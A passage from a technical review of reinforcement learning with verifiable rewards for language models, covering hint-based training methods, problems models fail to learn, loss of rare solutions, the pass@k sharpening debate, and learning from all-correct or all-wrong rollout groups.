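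Their remedy, HATCH, is to reduce the influence of hinted attempts as the model starts to succeed without them, which they call annealing. Let n be the share of unhinted groups in which every rollout fails and m the share with both successes and failures, each smoothed over recent steps. HATCH multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by

β = κ · (n / (n + m))⁵

capped at 1, where κ sets the overall strength. With κ at 1, the weight is 0.24 when 60 percent of groups fail completely and 20 percent are mixed. If the two shares swap, it is 0.001.

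| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks, no hints |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 47.58% |
| Hints with a fixed weight | 44.96% |
| Hints with a linearly falling weight | 48.25% |
| HATCH | 53.76% |

With a fixed weight, hints gave worse results than no hints. HATCH also trains the policy to write better hints, and it scored 50.16 percent without that training. The comparison with GRPO favors HATCH, however, because the two methods did not have equal compute. For each problem with eight failed attempts, HATCH generates four hints and 32 more attempts.

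### Correcting for the hint

Reweighting is another remedy. A guided rollout comes from the distribution π(y | x, g), where g is the hint, but the aim is to improve π(y | x), the policy without it. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, weight guided rollouts by the ratio of the two probabilities:

ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π(y | x, g)

The ratio is near 1 for a solution that the model could easily have written without the hint, and near 0 for one that depends heavily on it. If the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, the ratio averages p/q over successful guided rollouts and (1 − p)/(1 − q) over failed ones. With p at 0.1 percent and q at 25 percent, these averages are 0.004 and 1.33.

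Applying the correction exactly removes most of the hint's benefit. Guided rollouts succeed 25 percent of the time, but weighting reduces the contribution of their successes to 0.25 × 0.004, or 0.1 percent, the same as without the hint. The average update is then the ordinary policy gradient again, including its factor p(1 − p). The hint can still make that update less noisy by replacing rare large contributions with frequent small ones. Agrawal and colleagues point out that failures also contribute to the update, but the average gradient over failures is close to zero when p is close to zero.

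The actual algorithm applies the ratio to each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole rollout. Tokens that the model would probably have written anyway keep nearly their full weight, and the tokens that lose weight are mainly those that depend on the hint. This departure from the exact formula probably lets the method learn much from guided successes.

Agrawal and colleagues compared it with their own versions of POPE and PrefixRL. They used 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts, and trained two smaller Qwen models in the same way. The table shows average pass@1 on three mathematics benchmarks.

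| Model size | GRPO | PrefixRL | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 19.4% |

They conclude that uncorrected hints make small models worse than plain GRPO. The table shows this for PrefixRL, but POPE scored slightly higher than GRPO at every size. The results for the two smaller models come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. About two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain over GRPO came from one benchmark, Gaokao2023.

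The corrected method did not always enable models to solve the hard training problems. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 1.3 percent of them at pass@1, compared with 1.0 percent with GRPO and 6.1 percent with POPE. The method's better benchmark scores at that size must come mostly from something other than solving those problems.

### Keeping only verified answers

Phan and colleagues use hints to find correct answers and then train the model to give those answers without the hints. The model gets no hints in the first pass over the training set. After each pass, the hint for a problem grows by one segment of the reference solution if the model failed every attempt, and shrinks by one segment if it solved the problem at least once. The model also keeps making attempts without hints, which provide the ordinary reinforcement learning signal.

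The trainer accepts a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt in the same pass. It then fine-tunes the model to produce that answer from the original prompt, without the hint. This update doesn't shrink when the success rate is near zero. In a simplified model with two possible responses, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected time to learn grows with log(1/p₀) instead of 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting success rate. Maximum-likelihood training has the same advantage over the plain policy gradient.

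Their simulation also tested unreliable hints, using reference solutions that were wrong on three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, fine-tuning on the flawed solutions solved 12.8 percent, and the full method solved 99.5 percent, although it accepted only about seven hinted answers per run. So few were enough because the same kinds of decision came up in many problems, which is a favourable assumption. When the trainer accepted hinted answers without checking them, it did about as poorly as direct fine-tuning.

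With Qwen2.5-3B, the method averaged 26.8 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7 percent for GRPO and 21.8 percent for the best earlier hint-based method tested. Most of the gain came from MATH-500 and Minerva Math. On AIME, the hardest of the four for this model, the method scored 5.1 percent and GRPO scored 4.3 percent.

A hint can also influence the answer without appearing in the model's prompt. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICO, a method that gives the reference solution to a teacher model but not to the student. At each token, PICO keeps only the candidates that both models rank highly and picks among them according to the student's probabilities. If the resulting answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight failed rollouts in the group. This gave up to 80 percent of all-fail groups a correct answer. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct,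 was no larger than the students, so its main advantage was probably access to the solution.

### What the methods require

Most of these methods need a worked solution for every hard problem. Competition mathematics has plenty of these solutions, but many other tasks come only with a test or a final answer. PrefixRL can use the model's own successes if there is enough compute to find them, but it can't help with a problem that no available model ever solves. LatentRevise needs only a final answer that the model can write out, but unit tests don't supply one. Mahdavi and colleagues needed both reference solutions and a strong tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

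A solution with a wrong final answer does more harm when training uses hints. Without hints, the model may rarely produce that answer and so rarely be rewarded for it. A prefix of the faulty solution leads the model towards the wrong answer, and the verifier accepts it because the answer key contains the same error.

Hints also fail when the model can't use them. Mahdavi and colleagues' tutor could even carry out the step where the larger model was stuck, but 370 of 2,500 problems still ended without an accepted solution because the model kept ignoring or contradicting the hints. Qu and colleagues expect a similar limit on problems that require knowledge the model lacks, where it may have to learn from the text of the solution instead.

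## Is a first correct answer enough?

Partial credit, easier problems and hints can all give a model its first correct rollout on a problem it otherwise always fails. One correct rollout is sometimes enough. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, it learned the problem quickly after one chance success. But with a larger training set, a model can find correct answers to a problem and still fail it almost every time at the end of training. Training can also make a model lose rare solutions it could produce at the start.

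### Problems that stay hard

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models with GRPO, using dynamic sampling and eight rollouts per problem. They called a problem hard if the untrained model solved it less than 10 percent of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout for it during training but the final model solved it in fewer than 10 percent of 32 attempts. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table gives shares of the hard problems.

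| Model | No correct rollout in at least one run | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

Some problems may be unlearnable because they have too few correct rollouts. To test this, Chen, He and Zhao sampled 32 rollouts per problem and trained on one correct and seven wrong ones, reusing saved correct rollouts when necessary. This slowed progress on the learnable problems and did not help with the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 rollouts, did not meaningfully improve results either. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model also failed on the unlearnable problems, although it worked on the others. This suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

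Clipping does not seem to explain why some problems were unlearnable, though it can slow the learning of unlikely tokens. When the ratio of new to old probability is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, a token at 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent before clipping stops further updates from that batch, while a token at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent. DAPO raises the upper limit for this reason. But clipping affected unlearnable problems no more often than others, and their correct rollouts were not unusually improbable. Neither a higher limit nor removing the KL penalty helped.

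Chen, He and Zhao think the model represents these problems badly. They averaged the gradients of the correct rollouts on each problem and compared the directions. Easy problems had similar gradients, whereas the gradients of unlearnable problems bore little similarity to those of other problems or to each other. Learning to solve other problems would therefore do little to help the model solve the unlearnable ones.

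The reasoning behind the correct answers was also worse, according to scores from GPT-5-mini. In one example, the model has to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It describes the region as a square with an area of 256, multiplies by one-eighth without justification and gets 32, which happens to be correct. Reinforcing that rollout teaches the model nothing it can use on other problems.

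Practice on related problems didn't help much either. GPT-5 wrote similar problems and split the originals into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems easily but barely got better at the originals. One original asks for the positive integer x that satisfies x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². A variation changes little more than 379 to 991, but the cosine similarity between the two problems' gradients was only 0.30.

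Mid-training (continued pretraining on selected data before reinforcement learning) did raise gradient similarity. The experiment measured only the gradients, so it doesn't show that the problems became learnable.

### Unlearnable or just slow?

The replication *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times and found that the model did improve on the 156 problems that Chen, He and Zhao had labelled unlearnable for it. In every run, its average success rate on these problems rose by 12 to 13 percentage points over 120 steps, which put the average above the 10 percent threshold that had defined the group. The training reward on them rose about a third as fast as on the learnable problems. The replication used a shorter token limit than the original study, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

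The "unlearnable" label was unstable. The original rule drops a problem if any run never finds a correct answer, so each extra run is another chance to drop it. When the replication applied this rule to all five runs, only 74 problems counted as unlearnable. Dropping only the problems that went unsolved in all five runs left 228 unlearnable problems. A lack of reward in training was also weak evidence that the model couldn't solve a problem. Of 218 problems excluded for this reason, it solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

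The gradient evidence was weaker, but did not disappear, when problems were compared using the same number of correct rollouts. In the original comparison, gradients were 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. But unlearnable problems had a median of 8 correct rollouts to average over, compared with 65 for easy ones, and noisier averages look less similar. With 11 correct rollouts per problem, the ratio was 1.5, though only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had that many.

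Too few updates can't fully explain why models improve slowly on unlearnable problems. An unlearnable problem produced an average of 2.1 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.1 for a learnable one. But 22 percent of the unlearnable problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and the models still improved slowly on them. The cause remains unknown. Neither study used a model with more than about 3 billion parameters.

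### How training loses rare solutions

A problem can have several correct solutions, and a small group of rollouts will usually contain only the common ones. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group updates the policy without containing a particular rare solution. If the success rate is p, the rare solution has probability τ and the group has G rollouts, the chance is

(1 − τ)ᴳ − (p − τ)ᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

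The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare solution, and the other two subtract the zero-variance groups. With p at 50 percent and τ at 1 percent, the result is 49 percent for groups of 2, 92 percent for groups of 8, 72 percent for groups of 32 and 8 percent for groups of 256. The risk is greatest at intermediate group sizes because very small groups often leave the policy unchanged and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

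When a group doesn't contain the rare solution, the update raises the probability of the correct solutions it does contain. This can lower the probability of the rare one even while the overall success rate rises, just as the shortcut took probability from the honest solution in the earlier toy model.

Losing one of several correct solutions does no harm if the model can still solve the problem another way. But in Plyusov and colleagues' maze experiments, only one path per maze counted as correct, and pass@k for large k also fell. Training was therefore also making the model less able to solve mazes for which it had no alternative solution.

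They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. Their method, F-GRPO, weakens updates from nearly solved problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Rollouts per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
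| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

The results for different group sizes fit the formula, with pass@256 lowest at a group size of 8. F-GRPO restored pass@256 to the untrained model's level but didn't raise it above that level. Lowering the learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO recovered, so much of F-GRPO's benefit may come from changing the policy less.

Training doesn't always lower pass@k at high k. GRPO with groups of two ended above the untrained model, as did CISPO, a related algorithm that clips differently. CISPO reached 73.2 percent, or 76.8 with the F-GRPO weighting. On benchmarks outside mathematics, however, F-GRPO's pass@256 was 63.3 percent, compared with 70.7 for the untrained model.

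### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

These losses bear on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve, which is often called sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128.

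In one of their runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the untrained model still scored higher. They conclude that the untrained model limits what current methods can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did not have this limit in their comparison, where the distilled model scored higher at every number of attempts.

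Yue and colleagues also found, in a test on only two problems, that the untrained model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. They acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so their results concern what a model can find in a few hundred or a thousand attempts.

### What a fall in pass@256 means

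Pass@256 depends almost entirely on problems that the model rarely solves. If training raises a problem's success rate from 20 to 60 percent, pass@1 gains 40 points but pass@256 barely changes. If another problem's success rate falls from 1 to 0.2 percent, pass@1 barely changes but pass@256 drops from 92 to 40 percent. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model solves some new problems, if it loses a larger number of others.

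*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the MATH dataset. The trained model could solve some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Most of the loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

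They then updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed. They gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group mean, so these groups still changed the policy, as they do with Nie and colleagues' Sign advantage. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks. Their full method, Bayesian boundary gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much a higher success rate would probably add to pass@k. The table shows pass@256.

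| Benchmark | Untrained model | Plain policy gradient | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva Math | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG also raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points over the untrained model, so a model can become more reliable without losing its rare solutions. The table is much weaker evidence that training adds new solutions, because three of the four scores are within half a point of the untrained model's and the gain on AIME is three questions out of 30.

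### When zero isn't zero

Counts of newly solved problems also partly reflect chance. A problem that the model solves in 0.2 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 40 percent chance of being solved in the next, even with no training in between. Chance can also make it look as if the model has lost the ability to solve a problem.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO newly solved 5.4 percent of problems and lost 6.3 percent of those the base model could solve. Repeated sampling alone would produce some gains and losses, so these figures need a comparison with a second sample from the untrained model. In the MagicBeanStalk experiments, such a sample solved 9.5 percent of the problems that had seemed impossible after the first eight attempts.

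Pass@256 can also rise during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They still conclude that training only sharpened the model, partly because it could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal states, and these worked about equally well at every checkpoint. The classifier results cover one kind of internal change on an easy benchmark and don't rule out new abilities on harder problems.

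### Three replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that many of the untrained model's successes are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct answer only if another model judged its reasoning sound. Under this rule, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. It had little advantage on MATH-500 and the competition benchmark AMC23, and none on Minerva.

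Luck probably explains part of the AIME result but can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues manually checked the untrained model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions. On AIME 2024, they found at least one for five of six. The untrained models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

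Another reply is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite two projects. *ProRL*, which trained for longer, found new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron improved pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts and kept a clear lead on a recent programming benchmark. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, and a wider range of problems may matter more. In experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 15 more passes over the same MATH problems lowered pass@256.

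The clearest evidence of new ability comes from the DELTA puzzles, where Sun and colleagues' model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving nearly all the puzzles. If the first measurement covered all 100 test puzzles, it included 12,800 failures, which would put the average starting success rate below about 0.02 percent. Sampling luck can't explain a rise from there to nearly 100 percent. But the puzzles are artificial and closely related, and training needed partial credit to get started. The result shows that reinforcement learning can make a whole family of problems solvable, but it doesn't show that this usually happens on mixed sets of mathematics problems.

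A first correct answer also doesn't show that every part of the solution was new to the model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that greater reliability on familiar steps can be enough to solve a new problem. If a problem takes 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 30 to 95 percent raises the overall rate from about one in 29 billion to 36 percent. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it would almost certainly have failed before in any practical number of attempts.

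## Do updates on correct answers still improve reasoning at high success rates?

When a model solves a problem in nearly every rollout, most groups of rollouts are all correct and give GRPO no learning signal. A trainer could still reinforce those answers by dropping the baseline and giving each a weight of 1. In theory, the model learns very little from this once its success rate is close to 100 percent. But some models have kept improving on other problems long after they mastered the ones they trained on.

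### Why the updates cancel

Without a baseline, the average update on a problem is p · g₊, where g₊ is the average gradient over correct rollouts. It also equals p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋), as for any pass-or-fail reward, so

g₊ = (1 − p)(g₊ − g₋)

As p approaches 1, this average gradient shrinks to zero, even though the individual gradients don't. Each correct rollout pushes the policy towards its own wording and method, and away from those of the other correct rollouts. When nearly all rollouts are correct, these pushes nearly cancel.

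In a real batch the cancellation is incomplete, and most of what remains is noise. Suppose a single rollout's gradient is about as long as g₊ − g₋. At a success rate of 99 percent, the signal, which is the true average over correct rollouts, is a hundredth of that length. The random error in an average of eight rollouts is about a third of that length, or 35 times the signal. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about 10,000 rollouts, or about a million at a success rate of 99.9 percent. Subtracting a baseline of 0.99 cuts the noise to about a tenth, because each correct rollout then has a weight of only 0.01.

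The noise can also reduce diversity. Suppose a policy always solves a problem and uses two solutions equally often. Whichever one it samples next becomes more likely, so the split moves away from even. Later updates can move it back, but they tend to get smaller as the split becomes more uneven. Over a long run, the policy therefore strongly favours one solution most of the time.

If the average change to the parameters is close to zero, its average effect on every other problem is also close to zero, at least for small steps, even though the problems share parameters. Real training can depart from this theory because it takes larger steps, clips them, reuses each batch and often adds an entropy bonus.

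### One problem, two thousand steps

The best-known evidence of learning after saturation comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single problem. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 copies of the problem.

One of their problems is to find how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7. The untrained model usually got everything right up to the last step, a cube root. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of 128 samples and 12.8 in 6.3 percent.

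Accuracy on this problem approached 100 percent before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a run on a geometry problem, which the model also mastered before step 100, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. Training on the geometry problem raised the benchmark average from 17.6 percent to 35.7 percent. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9 percent.

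By step 1,860, the model's reasoning on the wind problem had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. It still wrote normal solutions to test problems and solved 74 percent of MATH-500.

### What drove the late gains?

The model still failed occasionally in these runs, so they don't show learning from correct answers alone. With 1,024 rollouts per step, a success rate of 99.9 percent produces about one failure per step, or more than 1,400 between steps 100 and 1,540. GRPO gives these rare failures a large weight. Wang and colleagues offer the same explanation and report that the policy-gradient part of the loss stayed above zero after step 100.

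The entropy bonus helped the model continue to produce those failures. Without it, the run on the wind problem improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the benchmark average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied, added another 0.8.

Much of the total gain came from learning to finish answers and put them in the expected format. The untrained model put a final answer in a box in only about 60 percent of its MATH-500 responses, and around 40 percent of the responses ended in repeated text. The next table shows the run's progress on the wind problem.

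| Step | Responses with a boxed answer | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 60 steps, when the share of boxed answers also rose. The last 4 points (21 questions out of 500) came while that share was flat or falling, so boxing doesn't explain them. Wang and colleagues often report the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which probably inflates differences of this size a little.

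They also changed what the training rewarded. The scores below are from MATH-500, using the best checkpoint from each run after training on the wind problem.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, with entropy bonus | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, with entropy bonus | 73.4% |
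| Reward for 4, with entropy bonus | 57.0% |

The run with only the entropy bonus peaked within about 20 steps, before its outputs became random and its accuracy fell to zero. The run rewarded for answering 4 is a useful control because the model learned to give that answer reliably, so it also went through saturation. It ended almost 18 points below the run rewarded for 12.8, so learning to give an arbitrary answer reliably is evidently not enough to produce the same improvement.

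The problem's content also matters. When Wang and colleagues reduced the wind problem to its cube root calculation, the benchmark average reached only 30.0 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for the full problem and 28.7 percent for a format reward on the larger training set. They suggest that the longer problem lets the model vary its reasoning more.

### Does it happen in other models?

The late gains are much less clear outside the Qwen math models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 17.5 to 19.0 percent with the wind problem, and nearly all its runs began to deteriorate before step 200. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points but began to deteriorate after about 100 steps.

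Qwen2.5-Math-7B could evidently already do most of what the training appeared to teach. Putting the wind problem and a solution written by the model in the prompt, without any training, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 51.0 to 75.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2 percent.

Wu and colleagues found that training on one logic puzzle improved accuracy on puzzles of the same type but carried over poorly to other types. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found wider transfer. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several disciplines worked even better.

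### Rewards that contain no information

Random rewards test the cancellation argument. If the reward has nothing to do with the answer, the average policy-gradient update is zero at any success rate, for the same reason that it is zero when every answer is correct. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, and true rewards by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

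Clipping is one possible cause. It limits some updates and not others, so updates that would have cancelled out no longer do. The net update may then favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs. But some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a signal.

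Memorization is another possible explanation. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 for the Qwen base model but found only marginal gains for its instruction-tuned version. It also showed that the choice of prompt template can understate a base model's ability.

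Earlier training affects the outcome even when the rollouts and rewards are identical. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. It trained both on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed.

Updates that should average out can therefore still raise some models' benchmark scores, so improvement in a Qwen math model is weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward. The evidence from the one-problem experiments is stronger than that from the random-reward ones, because the run rewarded for a wrong answer did much worse. But on AIME 2025, which is too recent for the model to have memorized, training on the wind problem raised accuracy only from 4.6 to 7.1 percent.

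### Rewarding groups in which every answer is correct

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, use all-correct groups directly. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves GRPO unchanged for mixed groups. In a zero-variance group, it gives each token its own advantage, based on the entropy H of the model's probabilities at that point. H is near zero when the model is almost certain which token comes next and high when it has several plausible options. The advantage of token t is

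all-correct group: Aₜ = α · Hₜ

all-wrong group: Aₜ = −α · (H_max − Hₜ)

where H_max is the highest entropy in the response and α sets the overall strength. With α at 0.1, take three tokens with entropies of 0, 0.5 and 2, where 2 is the highest in the response. In a correct answer their advantages are 0, 0.05 and 0.2, and in a wrong one −0.2, −0.15 and 0. The method thus reinforces the choices made at uncertain points in correct answers. In wrong answers it mostly penalizes the tokens the model was sure of, so that the model stays free to explore at the uncertain points.

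The cancellation argument also applies to entropy weighting. Hₜ depends only on the text before the token, so every token the model could choose at that position gets the same multiplier. If all possible rollouts are correct, the updates at each position still average to zero, apart from small effects of answer length.

An all-correct group can provide a signal from problems that the model still sometimes fails. If every rollout in such a group gets the same advantage, the average contribution is proportional to the chance of an all-correct group times the average gradient of correct rollouts, or pᴳ(1 − p), where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With groups of eight, this peaks at a success rate of about 89 percent, where it is nearly five times as large as at 99 percent. The contribution from all-wrong groups follows the mirror image of this curve and peaks at 11 percent.

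On Qwen3-8B-Base, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 5.15 points on six benchmarks. The largest gain was on OlympiadBench, where RL-ZVP scored 58.20 percent and GRPO scored 49.59 percent. But at the start of training, the model solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems in each batch, so nearly all its zero-variance groups contained only wrong answers. GRPO's accuracy also dropped sharply during the first 200 updates, while RL-ZVP's rose steadily. Early penalties for wrong answers could explain much of the 8.61-point gain on OlympiadBench.

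For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Le and colleagues tested the two kinds of group separately. Accuracy and pass@8 are averages over three benchmarks.

| Zero-variance groups used | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.79% | 66.41% |
| All-correct only | 47.75% | 66.26% |
| All-wrong only | 47.25% | 66.70% |
| Both | 49.90% | 69.77% |
| Both, with advantages of +1 and −1 | 46.88% | 66.05% |

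All-correct groups added about 1 point by themselves, and all-wrong groups added about half a point. Together they added 3.1 points, more than the sum of the two. Over two-thirds of that came from AMC23, which has only 40 questions, so the extra gain from combining them may be partly luck.

Plain reinforcement, in the last row, gained almost nothing over GRPO, as the cancellation argument predicts. But the comparison changed both the size of the updates and their distribution over tokens. An advantage of 1 on every token is much larger than 0.1 times the entropy, and RL-ZVP itself fell below GRPO when α rose to 0.3. A run with a small constant advantage would have separated the two effects. Halving α to 0.05 also removed RL-ZVP's whole gain.

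### Only correct answers, or only wrong ones?

A trainer can also drop all the wrong answers and reinforce the correct ones. This resembles rejection sampling, in which a model is fine-tuned on those of its own answers that pass a check. Alternatively, the trainer can penalize wrong answers and ignore correct ones. For tiny steps on fresh rollouts, both methods have the same average effect, because the gradients average to zero over all rollouts, but they differ in noise. If individual gradients are similar in size, then at a success rate of 99 percent, training on the failures has about a tenth of the noise of training on the successes. At 1 percent, training on the successes is less noisy by the same factor.

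*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared updates on correct answers with updates on incorrect ones, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with eight rollouts per problem.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
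| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Reinforcing only correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@256 on MATH by almost 6 points. Test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it. This run also had the highest share of fully solved training problems, so a growing share of its updates came from these problems, where updates should mostly cancel. Training on wrong answers avoids this because a problem stops contributing updates once the model produces no wrong answers to it.

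The result was starker for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its "thinking" mode off. The model already scored 94.5 percent on MATH with that mode on. Training only on wrong answers brought it to 94.0 percent without the mode, and GRPO to 93.9. Training only on correct answers didn't improve it at all, apparently because it reinforced the model's weaker way of answering.

Since the average updates are equal in theory, the difference probably arises because real training takes larger steps and reuses batches. After the first update from a batch, GRPO-style probability ratios scale up the updates on answers that have just become more likely and scale down those on answers that have become less likely. This would make positive-only training sharpen the policy more than the simple formula implies, at least until clipping stops it.

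But training on wrong answers cannot fully replace training on correct ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that positive-only training rapidly lowered entropy and shortened answers, but training on either kind alone damaged reasoning, and the damage grew as training continued. On a Qwen math model, negative-only training performed about as well as DAPO at pass@32, which suggests that Zhu and colleagues' result depends on the model already giving good answers a high probability.

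### Does the reasoning become sounder?

A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so a model at 100 percent may still have something to learn. Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers improves the reasoning too. Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

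sound reasoning: (1 − c)(a − b)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(a − b)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning gains probability as long as a is greater than b. The theorem assumes this, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when a model has a habit that is wrong but happens to give the right answer.

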